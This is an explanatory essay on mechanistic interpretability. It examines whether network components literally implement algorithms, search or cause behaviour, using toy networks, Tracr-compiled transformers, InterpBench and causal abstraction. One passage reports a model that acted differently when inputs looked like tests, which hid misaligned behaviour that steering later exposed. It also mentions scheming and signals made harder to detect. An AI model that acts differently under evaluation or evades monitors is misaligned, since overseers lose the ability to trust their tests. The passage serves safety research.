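# Neural network components described as programs, agents and causes: what is literal and what is metaphor

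## What the descriptions claim and what would make them literally true

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many simple connected elements. Engineers choose how the elements connect, and a training procedure then adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network uses to get from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find those steps by examining the network's internal workings. The field's name dates from 2020, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the work back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that the units of a trained network could encode recognisable properties of the things it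 had learned about.

Researchers often describe the parts of neural networks with everyday words for programs, agents and causes. They write that some part of a network implements an algorithm, that an attention head looks for a name, or that one component causes the answer. It isn't obvious that any of these words apply to a large array of numbers. Some of the descriptions are literally true, some are true in a narrower sense that the researcher has in mind, and some are only metaphors. To tell which are which, we need to know something about the parts and the experiments, and to decide what the words would have to mean for the descriptions to be true.

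### The parts of a network

The smallest part is the unit, or artificial neuron. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) gives a common formula for its activation. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. With inputs x₁ and x₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, the activation is max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Real networks usually add a constant to the sum, and many use a smoother function than the sharp cut at zero.

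One simple network has two units, A and B, and an output that adds their activations. Each unit's activation is its weighted sum of the two inputs, or 0 if that sum is negative. Unit A has the weights 1 and −1, so on the inputs 5 and 2 its activation is 5 − 2 = 3. On the inputs 2 and 5 its sum is −3, so its activation is 0. Unit B has the weights −1 and 1, so its activation is 0 in the first case and 3 in the second. The output is 3 both times, and for any two inputs it is the distance between them. Many of the difficulties with large networks already appear in this one, which is small enough to check by hand.

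Units are arranged in layers, and in the simplest arrangement every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Today's language models mostly use a design called the transformer, which keeps a list of activations for each word or word fragment in the text and adds another component, the attention head. At each position, an attention head scores the positions up to that point, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to blend the information it copies from them. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) use "induction heads" as their example in *Mechanistic?*. Given the text "ABABA", a model can predict "B" because some heads locate an earlier "A" while others attend to whatever came after it.

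Features and circuits are parts of a network that engineers did not design. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, or a weighted combination of units (sometimes a single unit), that researchers take to represent some property, such as positive sentiment. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. They usually test its faithfulness, which is how closely the subset alone reproduces what the whole network does.

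Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside the network and for the property outside it that the pattern is about. They recommend the philosophers' terms "vehicle" for the pattern and "content" for the property. Experimenters can change only the vehicle, so claims about content need further argument. Duede (2023) doubted that the evidence supported such claims in general, whether about units, layers or weights. Interpretability researchers partly agree, because many units are polysemantic, meaning they become active for several unrelated things.

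### The experiments

The easiest experiment is to record activations over many inputs and look for a match with some property. Unit A is above zero exactly when the first number is the larger one, so a researcher could call it a "first-is-larger detector". The match is real, but it doesn't show that the rest of the network uses it. In the blog post *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke imagines a mind-reader fluent in German who scans the brain of someone who can't recognise a German verb. The mind-reader could still build a pattern that matches German verbs from the person's reactions to various combinations of letters, but only by using the mind-reader's own knowledge of German.

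Interventions get around this problem. The experimenter sets part of the network to a chosen value and lets the rest run as usual. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching gives the component the value it had on a different input. In the toy network, on the inputs 5 and 2, the results look like this:

| What the experimenter does | A | B | Output |
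|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ablates A (sets it to zero) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablates B (sets it to zero) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Patches A with its value from the inputs 9 and 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Patches B with its value from the inputs 1 and 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

B does half of the network's work, but ablating it changes nothing here because B is idle on this input. Patching B puts the network into a state that no pair of inputs could produce, with A and B both above zero. The 7 shows that B is connected to the output, but it doesn't safely support a stronger conclusion.

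Not everyone in the field runs such experiments. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of "mechanistic", ranging from the narrowest, which requires a claim about causal mechanisms, to the broadest, which covers all of AI interpretability. They also observed that current work described as mechanistic rarely mentions causality.

### Programs, agents and causes

Descriptions of neural networks as programs go back to the field's founding documents. A 2021 paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, quoted by Saphra and Wiegreffe, gave the field its first explicit definition: "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled file. A 2024 workshop described the target of this work as "the algorithms implemented by neural networks".

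Right answers aren't enough to make a sentence like that literally true. There are at least two recipes for the distance between two numbers. One is to subtract each number from the other, replace the negative result with zero, and add. The other is to find the larger number, find the smaller, and subtract. The toy network's outputs fit both recipes perfectly. But the larger-minus-smaller recipe needs a stage at which something holds the larger number, and the toy has no such stage: the inputs 5 and 2 leave A and B at 3 and 0, and so do the inputs 7 and 4, so nothing computed from A and B could recover whether the larger number was 5 or 7. The subtract-both-ways recipe matches step by step, and interventions bear it out. Setting A to 8 does to the output what writing 8 in place of that intermediate result would do to the recipe. This is the standard for literal truth here: the parts of the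 algorithm correspond to parts of the network, and changes to matching parts have matching effects. (Causal abstraction is the formal theory of this relation.)

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw the same distinction. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the network's outputs, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate values also closely match the network's activations layer by layer. They also borrow from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated three questions about any information-processing system: what it computes and why, what algorithm and representations it uses, and what physical machinery it runs on. Saying that a network "implements" an algorithm answers the second question. Researchers can look up every weight, so the machinery is hardly in doubt.

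Saphra and Wiegreffe use agent-like language when they explain induction heads as "attention heads that search for a previous occurrence" of a token. Their essay is itself about imprecise vocabulary in the field, which suggests how natural such language has become.

Literal searching requires behaviour that changes to reach the goal when the goal moves or the usual route to it is blocked. Someone searching for keys moves on when a drawer is empty, tries another way in when it is locked, and stops when the keys turn up. An induction head meets part of this test, because its attention shifts to the earlier "A" when that "A" is moved. But the head has no other route to try, and it computes its scores the same way whether or not the text contains an "A" to find. This rough test is already hard for a single head to pass, and researchers have proposed stricter tests for agency.

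Discrete-cause descriptions name one component as the source of a behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that much of the field's work aims at "localizing model behaviors to fine-grained model components", and Williams and colleagues praise mechanistic explanations for revealing "the components and activities responsible for a phenomenon". For such a description to be literally true, the component has to make a difference to the behaviour. It also has to be separable, meaning that an experimenter can change it without changing the other parts and that the effect doesn't belong to a larger arrangement of parts. In the toy network, "A causes the answer" is fair for the inputs 5 and 2 but false for the inputs 2 and 5.

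### Literal, technical and figurative readings

A reader can take "the head searches for an earlier A" literally, technically or figuratively. In the literal reading, "searches" has its ordinary meaning. In the technical reading, the researcher has given the word a narrower meaning, perhaps "puts most of its attention on positions where the token matches the current one". In the figurative reading, the word means only that what the head does resembles searching.

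Biologists ran into this problem earlier. Smortchkova's review of *Pieces of Mind* (2018), by the philosopher Carrie Figdor, mentions a 2009 neuroscience article whose title describes neurons as representing confidence in a decision. Figdor's book is the main defence of taking such language literally. In *1. The Problem*, she lists peer-reviewed reports that fruit flies and plants make decisions, slime moulds and neurons have preferences, and bacteria converse. Her view, Literalism, is that these verbs are "literal with sameness of reference", a phrase from the book quoted in its Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review. On this view, "prefer" refers to the same capacity in a neuron as in a person, and we have to drop the assumption that the human version sets the standard.

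Figdor defends her view by trying to eliminate three rivals. The first is that such sentences are nonsense. The philosopher Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Max Bennett hold this because they think only a whole creature can decide anything. In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor argues that it is no fallacy to give a part the same capacity as the whole. A planet rotates, for example, and so do the atomic nuclei inside it. The second rival is that the sentences are metaphors. She objects that this view assumes the words mean something too human to apply elsewhere.

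Figdor's positive evidence, in *2. The Evidence*, comes from mathematical models that fit both people and other things. She relies on the drift-diffusion model of choice between two options, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold and triggers a response. Psychologists built the model on data from people, and it captures how they trade speed against accuracy, but it also fits fruit flies. She argues that scientists don't decide whether the model fits, so the fit is objective, if provisional, evidence that flies really do make decisions.

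Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, replies that a shared equation shows only that two things have a formal relation in common, which seems right. Equations for the flow of fluids also fit road traffic, and nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. Other models of human decision-making, which describe how a person compiles options and picks a strategy, don't apply to flies at all. The reply applies at least as strongly to artificial networks, where it is easy to find a formula that also describes some human capacity.

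In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor claims only that the new statements can be true or false, and she says they may turn out false. She also restricts literalism to living things for now, adding that the restriction "may well be temporary given significant advances in artificial intelligence". A literalist about networks would read "the head searches" as a factual claim, and might judge it false.

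Figdor regards the third rival, the technical reading, as the strongest in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*. It holds that when scientists apply the words to non-humans, the words refer either to mere patterns of behaviour or to some lesser relative of the human capacity. She says nobody has offered a principled way to separate these uses from the human ones on either version. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers that a capacity can be similar to the human one without being a lesser copy of it. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020), a commentary on the book, argues that most of these uses only extend senses, possibly behaviourist ones, that the words already had.

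The technical reading is easier to defend for networks than for flies, because a researcher can define exactly what "search" means for an attention head and then measure it. But when the word is repeated outside the paper without the definition from the methods section, readers may assume its ordinary meaning.

### Dennett on agents and patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would say that we can learn whether a system has goals without opening it up. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we predict from its material make-up and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume it will do what it was designed to do, as most people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour they set. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe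 and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett tries the intentional stance on chess computers, clams, thermostats and lightning. He counts anything whose behaviour it predicts "reliably and voluminously" as a believer in the fullest sense.

Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that agency is more than an observer's interpretation, because a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, suppose a frame of 900 dots shows black and white bars, with some dots flipped at random. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "bars, ten black then ten white, except at these dots" takes fewer if there are few exceptions. With enough noise, listing the exceptions uses up all the bits saved, and the pattern is gone.

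The test applies easily to networks. For whole numbers from 1 to 100, the toy network has 10,000 input pairs, and "the distance between them" replaces the whole table of outputs. A description can pass even if it is wrong on some inputs, which matters because most descriptions of large networks are. But both recipes for distance compress the table equally well, so compressing the outputs alone justifies a claim about what a network computes, but not about how it computes it.

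Describing a system as an agent raises a related problem. In a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why a system that has looked like an agent in every situation so far should still look like one in a new situation. Past success with the intentional stance doesn't answer this by itself. In reply, jbkjr said that one could demand predictions that hold up in new situations, and agreed that getting them would require assumptions about the system's inner workings.

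Goedecke suggests that the various positions philosophers take on beliefs are also available for the concepts researchers find in networks. A realist thinks that a description such as "this feature represents positive sentiment" is right or wrong about something that exists whether or not anyone looks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold a strong form of realism, in which networks contain explanations of their own behaviour and researchers extract them. An instrumentalist asks only whether the description helps to predict and control the network. An eliminativist expects a better vocabulary to replace such descriptions, as Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to eliminate talk of beliefs. Dennett calls his position mild realism, although Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, finds an instrumentalism in it that he would like to remove.

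There are also intermediate positions. Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They point out that sparse autoencoders, a tool for extracting features, split the same network into more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings, and they would choose between the results according to the purpose of the analysis. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues against the eliminativist that the existence of a mechanistic description does not by itself make psychological descriptions redundant, since the two may belong to different levels in Marr's scheme.

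This disagreement matters less than one might expect. All parties accept the result of an ablation. They disagree about whether two descriptions that predict equally well can differ in truth. Even so, an instrumentalist who counts predictions about interventions as well as outputs will agree with the realist about which recipe the toy network follows.

### Causes as what makes a difference

The account of causation that best fits these experiments comes from the philosopher James Woodward, chiefly in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, in at least some background conditions. An intervention, in his sense, sets X independently of whatever normally sets it, affects Y only through X, and doesn't occur together with some other cause of Y. A barometer's reading falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by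 hand doesn't produce a storm, so the reading isn't a cause of the storm.

Neural networks are almost ideal for this approach, because an experimenter can set any activation to any value and rerun everything else exactly. In the toy network, ablating B on the inputs 5 and 2 did not change the output, but setting B to 4 moved it to 7, so B is a cause of the output by Woodward's standard. A single ablation without effect is therefore weak evidence that a part doesn't matter, and it is weaker still when the network has spare parts. Suppose a designer adds a duplicate of A and lets the output use whichever of the two is larger. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both reduces the output to zero. Woodward's account still counts A as a cause because it allows other variables to be held fixed, and when the duplicate is held at zero, changing A changes the output.

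In a large network, a great many components will therefore count as a cause of almost any behaviour. Calling one component *the* cause is a far stronger claim. It requires comparisons showing that other components make little difference, that the effect recurs over many inputs, and that it survives changes in the rest of the network. If the unit is polysemantic, meaning that it represents several things, setting its value alters all of them at once. The experiment then shows that the unit matters, but not which of the things it represents produced the effect.

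### Three questions for any such description

A description of a component can be checked by asking what the researchers showed, which intervention they used, and what the wording adds. Suppose someone writes that unit A in the toy network "looks for cases where the first number is larger". Recorded activations show that A is above zero in exactly those cases. Ablation and patching show that the output depends on A's exact value, so A also passes on *how much* larger the first number is, which the description leaves out. "Looks for" adds a goal that none of these experiments tested. The unit subtracts the second number from the first and outputs zero if the result is negative.

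## Transformers compiled from written programs

Researchers can write an algorithm first and derive the weights of a small transformer from it. This is the surest way to know which algorithm a network implements. In a transformer built this way, "this head carries out line three" is as literal as any statement about ordinary software.

### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a small programming language called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program starts with two sequences: the input's tokens (words or characters) and their positions, numbered from 0. It builds new sequences of the same length with two kinds of operation.

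Elementwise operations work on each position separately. For example, adding 1 to the position numbers of a three-token input turns 0, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. These operations correspond to a transformer's feed-forward layers, which also process one position at a time. A programmer moves information between positions with two operations, select and aggregate. Select marks the pairs of positions that satisfy a rule. Aggregate then averages, for each position, the values at the positions marked for it. Together they correspond to an attention head. To reverse a word, for example, select pairs each position with the one equally far from the opposite end, and aggregate copies the token from there.

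RASP leaves out whatever a transformer can't do. For example, it has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues also don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, since nobody knows how to write one in any programming language.

A RASP program shows one way a transformer could do a task, but a trained transformer may do it differently. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to count, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur equally often. It reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns like the program's, but it had also been trained to match those patterns. They also compared other trained transformers with RASP programs for the same tasks. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the resemblance varied, with only a partial match for reversing a sequence.

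### One program, line by line

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) removed this uncertainty with Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Tracr works out which operations depend on which and what values each can take. It then translates each operation into a ready-made attention or feed-forward block, arranges the blocks in layers and writes out the weights. Every layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position. Tracr reserves a separate part of this list for each of the program's variables.

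The main example in the paper computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line becomes a feed-forward layer that writes 1 in the slot for `is_x` wherever the token is "x". The second and third lines become a single attention head in the next layer. Select fixes where the head attends, and aggregate fixes what it copies. The network also has an attention layer before these two and a feed-forward layer after them, but both do nothing and are there only because the design alternates the two types. On the input x, a, c, x, the values are:

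| Token | `is_x`, from the feed-forward layer | Where the head attends | `frac_prevs`, from the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | position 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | positions 1 and 2, half each | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | positions 1 to 3, a third each | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | positions 1 to 4, a quarter each | 1/2 |

The match is slightly inexact because a transformer's attention formula never gives a position a share of exactly zero. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 to make the unwanted shares negligible.

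"Implements" is literally true here, because changing a value in the network affects the outputs in the same way as changing the matching value in the program. Setting `is_x` to 1 at the "a", for example, would make the outputs 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4 in both the network and the program.

The head attends equally to every position up to its own, whatever the tokens are, and the previous layer distinguishes an "x" from an "a". But because ablating the head removes the answer, a researcher could still misdescribe it as a head that "looks for x's" or "counts the x's". The mistake is obvious from the source code, which a trained network doesn't have.

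### What compression changes

Compiled networks are inefficient. This one uses 14 numbers per position for a very simple task. Trained networks, by contrast, seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Lindner and colleagues therefore compressed their networks. They trained one matrix to translate between the original residual stream and a smaller one, and kept every other weight fixed. The training penalised differences from the original network in the final output and in the output of each layer.

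The "x"-counting network did about as well with 6 numbers per position as with 14. In a version with 8, the variables that matter to the task mostly kept their own dimensions. The indicators for the irrelevant letters disappeared, and the position numbers occupied overlapping directions.

Compression preserved a second program less faithfully. This program sorts lists of numbers that contain no repeats. It counts how many tokens are smaller than each token, which gives that token's place in the sorted list, and then moves the token there. After compression the network still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for the target place. The compiled network has a separate dimension for every possible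 place, while the compressed one seems to use a single number.

The sorting algorithm may well have survived this change, but the compiler's labels no longer described the network correctly. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback because the labels were supposed to be the known answer. The mismatch arose even though the training rewarded the network for staying close to the original at every layer, which ordinary training does not do.

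### Testing interpretability methods against a known answer

When a method finds a circuit in a trained network, there is no known correct circuit to check it against. Compiled networks have known circuits, but they are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero and nothing is in superposition. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new networks to copy the circuits of compiled ones, so that the new networks would have known circuits but look more like ordinary trained networks.

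Gupta and colleagues' training method applies activation patching to matching components of the two networks, using the same inputs for both, and penalises the new network if its output then differs from the compiled network's. An earlier version of the method never patched the components outside the circuit, so these could carry part of the computation unnoticed, and Gupta and colleagues found that they did. Their version adds a penalty whenever patching an outside component changes the answer.

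Of the collection's 86 networks, 85 are based on compiled programs and one was trained on a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had proposed for GPT-2. The 16 networks in the main evaluation passed every patching test on held-out data. Replacing components outside the circuit with their average values also had no effect on the answers, but setting them to zero changed some outputs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, and add that many researchers distrust this zeroing method. So even in a benchmark built to have known answers, whether a component seems to belong to the circuit can depend on how the experimenter intervenes.

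Gupta and colleagues used the 16 networks to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to find which ones matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components can be left out. Earlier tests on circuits that researchers had found by hand had shown no significant difference between the two. Edge attribution patching estimates the same effects as ACDC with less computation, using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Its basic version did badly, but a refined version did not differ significantly from ACDC.

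Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on these small networks will not give faithful results on large language models. That seems too strong, because a gradient-based method might fail here for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary networks. They found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. Lindner and colleagues more cautiously treat success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement, and allow that some methods might rely on properties that only real networks have.

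Compiled networks can also serve as training data. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated a large set of RASP programs with their compiled weights and trained a model to recover the program from the weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. Functional equivalence is a weaker success than exact recovery because two programs can give the same outputs by different steps, as the two recipes for the distance between two numbers do.

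### Trained weights as a compiled binary

Many interpretability researchers hope to do something similar for networks that nobody compiled. The best-known statement of this idea is Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). Programmers who reverse engineer software start from a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces, without the source code's variable names and comments. Olah compares a network's weights to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs it, its activations to memory, and its units or feature directions to variables.

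Olah uses the comparison with ordinary programs to answer the worry that there are too many possible images or texts for anyone to understand a network by checking its outputs one by one. Ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs to check, yet people understand them because the code describes the behaviour in far less space than a list of cases would. A network's weights are also a finite description, so in principle someone could read them. The reader would first have to divide the activations into variables, since a weight specifies only how one activation affects another. Olah points out that a line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless until we know what x and y are.

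Tracr's networks are literally compiled programs. The compiler translates the source program into an intermediate language, Craft, which Lindner and colleagues liken to assembly code, before producing the weights. Part of the comparison to a compiled program is also literally true of trained networks, because their weights are complete, a computer can run them, and they have no labels.

The analogy with decompiling software fails because of how a trained network gets its weights. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah himself says that training turns an objective directly into a network and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Someone who decompiles software tries to recover source code that existed, whereas someone who decompiles a trained network has to write the code for the first time, and several different versions might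 fit equally well.

If the compiled network counted every "y" as an "x", we could call that a bug, because we know what the programmer wanted. A trained network has no programmer's intention to appeal to. Its training objective specifies which outputs are good, but usually not the steps in between. An odd intermediate value may make its answers worse, but it can't be a mistake in carrying out a plan for those steps.

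The most serious gap is that training doesn't guarantee separate variables, as Tracr does. Olah suggests that a network's activation function often encourages features to line up with single units, much as processors that work on bytes encourage programmers to store data in bytes. But he admits that many units are polysemantic and calls this "a really tricky problem". He concludes that the field can probably succeed only if activations divide into parts that people can understand independently. So for trained networks, the comparison includes a prediction that activations divide this way, which researchers still have to test.

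It has nevertheless shaped how researchers describe the field's aim. Neel Nanda, who later led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, started from it when he defined mechanistic interpretability on the podcast AXRP (2023). *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly "in a format as explicit as pseudocode".

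### Training networks that can be read back as programs

Another option is to make trained networks more like compiled ones. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restricted a transformer so that any result of training corresponds to a program. Each attention head reads particular named variables, attends to one position at a time, and writes its result to its own slot. It selects the position by a rule that a programmer could write as a list of cases. Training determines the variables and the rules, and a script then converts the trained network into Python code that computes exactly the same function.

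This worked well on short inputs. Friedman and colleagues tried seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP. The networks scored above 99% on five tasks and did worst, at 75.69%, on listing tokens in order of frequency. On a more practical task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, the best of these networks did slightly better than a standard transformer.

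A program can describe a network exactly without giving a reader a simple account of how it works. One network that learned to sort sequences of up to eight tokens became a Python program of about 300 lines, full of rules of thumb. In one head, the early positions attend to a "1" if the sequence contains one, which makes "1" a more likely output there, and later positions do the same with "4". Friedman and colleagues write that this head "looks for a 1 or a 4". The phrase has an exact technical meaning here, because the code specifies what the head does in every case. But no single line, and perhaps no group of lines, amounts to "sort the list".

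The approach has also scaled badly so far. Accuracy fell on longer inputs and larger vocabularies, and in the hardest setting a standard transformer was more accurate by over 50 percentage points. Friedman and colleagues attribute this mostly to the training procedure, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program of this kind by hand but training failed to find it. Work on the idea has continued with a 2025 paper called *Adaptive Transformer Programs* and a tool that verifies such programs by translating them into logical formulae, both cited in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026).

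OpenAI has used a looser version of the same strategy. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) describes its work on "circuit sparsity", which trains language models from scratch so that small sets of parts account for particular behaviours. The GPT-2 circuit that researchers published in 2022 had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. Gao reports that his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. He concedes that the comparison is awkward, because his team built its networks to be readable while the earlier researchers had to work with GPT-2 as it was.

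### Is full reverse engineering the right aim?

By 2025 Nanda had moved away from the goal he described on the podcast. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that his team had given up pursuing complete reverse engineering in favour of problems with measurable results. The team was disappointed with progress, including its own. Superposition was still an obstacle, and the tools for untangling it left persistent errors. Interventions were also hard to interpret because when one component is ablated, others compensate for it. Nanda sees some progress on networks designed to be readable, but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable models.

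His main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the company's tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because it behaved differently when the input looked like a test. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the original result was misleading.

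Gao thinks partial methods like this will eventually stop working, and that people without a deeper understanding won't know when. He compares them to debugging software with print statements, where each one shows a little but the overall picture can mislead. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger. It would matter most when two hypotheses about a model, such as that it is scheming and that it isn't, predict the same behaviour. He also argues that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding, for instance by replacing everything outside a proposed circuit with average values and checking whether the behaviour survives. But he says every current technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests devised so far.

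One commenter on Gao's post called the goal impossible because no person could hold all the detail in a large model, and answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. Another defended Gao, arguing that pragmatic methods are limited because using a signal from inside a network to correct it creates pressure that can make the signal harder to detect.

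The two sides disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Nanda says that ambitious work should continue as one bet among several, and Gao grants that full understanding might be impossible. The objection about hidden structure is strong against a guarantee about a whole model, but much weaker against a claim about one behaviour on a stated range of inputs, which is all that most papers on circuits claim.

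They do disagree about how to judge success, which matters for program-like descriptions. Nanda would assess even ambitious work by its results on practical tasks. The Sonnet experiment passes that test and is good evidence that one direction affects the model's behaviour. But the experiment would have succeeded equally well whatever algorithm the model was running, even if no short program described what the model was doing.

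## A network that compares two pairs: when does a network implement an algorithm?

A compiled network is built from a known program, but a researcher studying a trained network has to propose an algorithm and then show that the network implements it. We therefore need a standard for "implements" that doesn't depend on someone having written the program first. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains the leading standard using the hierarchical equality task, a puzzle from animal psychology.

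The puzzle is to decide whether the relation between the objects in one pair (same or different) also holds in a second pair. For two squares and two circles, the answer is yes. It is also yes for a square with a circle and a star with a moon, because the objects differ in both pairs. For two squares and a star with a moon, it is no. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but researchers have not found success in other primates or in pigeons. Some cognitive scientists argued that the task requires rules for manipulating symbols, and that neural networks would not generalize correctly to new objects. Networks have since done this, which raises the question of whether they learned something like those rules in training.

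### The algorithm as a causal model

The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then whether the two results agree. Geiger and colleagues write it as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and B₂ does the same for the last two. The answer, C, is 1 if B₁ equals B₂ and 0 otherwise. We intervene on the model by replacing a variable's rule with a fixed value. On the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so C is 0. If we fix B₂ at 1, C becomes 1.

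A neural network is a causal model too, with units as variables and weighted sums as rules. This makes it possible to ask whether the small model is a simplified version of the large one. To answer, we need an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. We also need a way to translate interventions, so that setting certain units in the network corresponds to setting B₁ in the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the following holds for every intervention that has a translation:

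```
translate(run the network with the intervention)
    = run the algorithm with translate(the intervention)
```

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the algorithm. If we include the case of no intervention, the network and the algorithm must also agree on ordinary inputs.

The theory is not specific to neural networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) mentions applications to weather patterns, batteries and epidemics, where researchers also want to replace many small variables with a few large ones.

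### A hand-built network that meets the condition

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the condition with a network whose weights they chose by hand. Its first layer is the toy network for the distance between two numbers, built twice. With the inputs x₁ to x₄, and with any negative result replaced by zero, the units are:

- Unit 1 = x₁ − x₂ and unit 2 = x₂ − x₁
- Unit 3 = x₃ − x₄ and unit 4 = x₄ − x₃
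- Unit 5 = (unit 1 + unit 2) − (unit 3 + unit 4), and unit 6 is the same subtraction the other way round
- Unit 7 = unit 1 + unit 2, and unit 8 = unit 3 + unit 4
- Output = unit 5 + unit 6 − 0.99 × (unit 7 + unit 8)

The alignment map sets B₁ to 1 if units 1 and 2 have equal activations, which on ordinary inputs happens only when both are zero. It does the same for B₂ with units 3 and 4, and sets C to 1 if the output is zero. Units 5 to 8 correspond to nothing in the algorithm. The table shows two ordinary runs and one patch, in which units 1 and 2 receive their values from the other input.

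| Run | Units 1–4 | Units 5–8 | Output | Translation (B₁, B₂, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Inputs 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, with units 1 and 2 patched from 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

To check the condition, we make the same change in the algorithm. B₁ is 0 on the inputs 0, 1, 0, 0, so the patch translates into "set B₁ to 0". B₂ is 0 on the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, so with B₁ also set to 0, the algorithm gives C = 1. The network's patched output also translates into C = 1, so the two routes agree, as they do for every other patch of this kind.

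Some copies of the article print the last two weights as 0.99, but the example works only with −0.99. With 0.99, the patched run would give 1.98, and so would every ordinary input with two unequal pairs, which should give zero.

Patching unit 2 alone can put the network into an impossible state, as patching B did in the toy network. If the first pair is (1, 0) and unit 2 is given the value it has for the pair (0, 1), then units 1 and 2 are both at 1. The alignment map translates the first pair as "same" because the activations are equal, but the later units respond as they would to a difference of 2. Geiger and colleagues' definition for this case excludes such patches because it covers only interventions that set whole groups of units to values the groups actually take on some input. So even for a network designed to implement an algorithm, the claim that it does so depends on which interventions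 are allowed.

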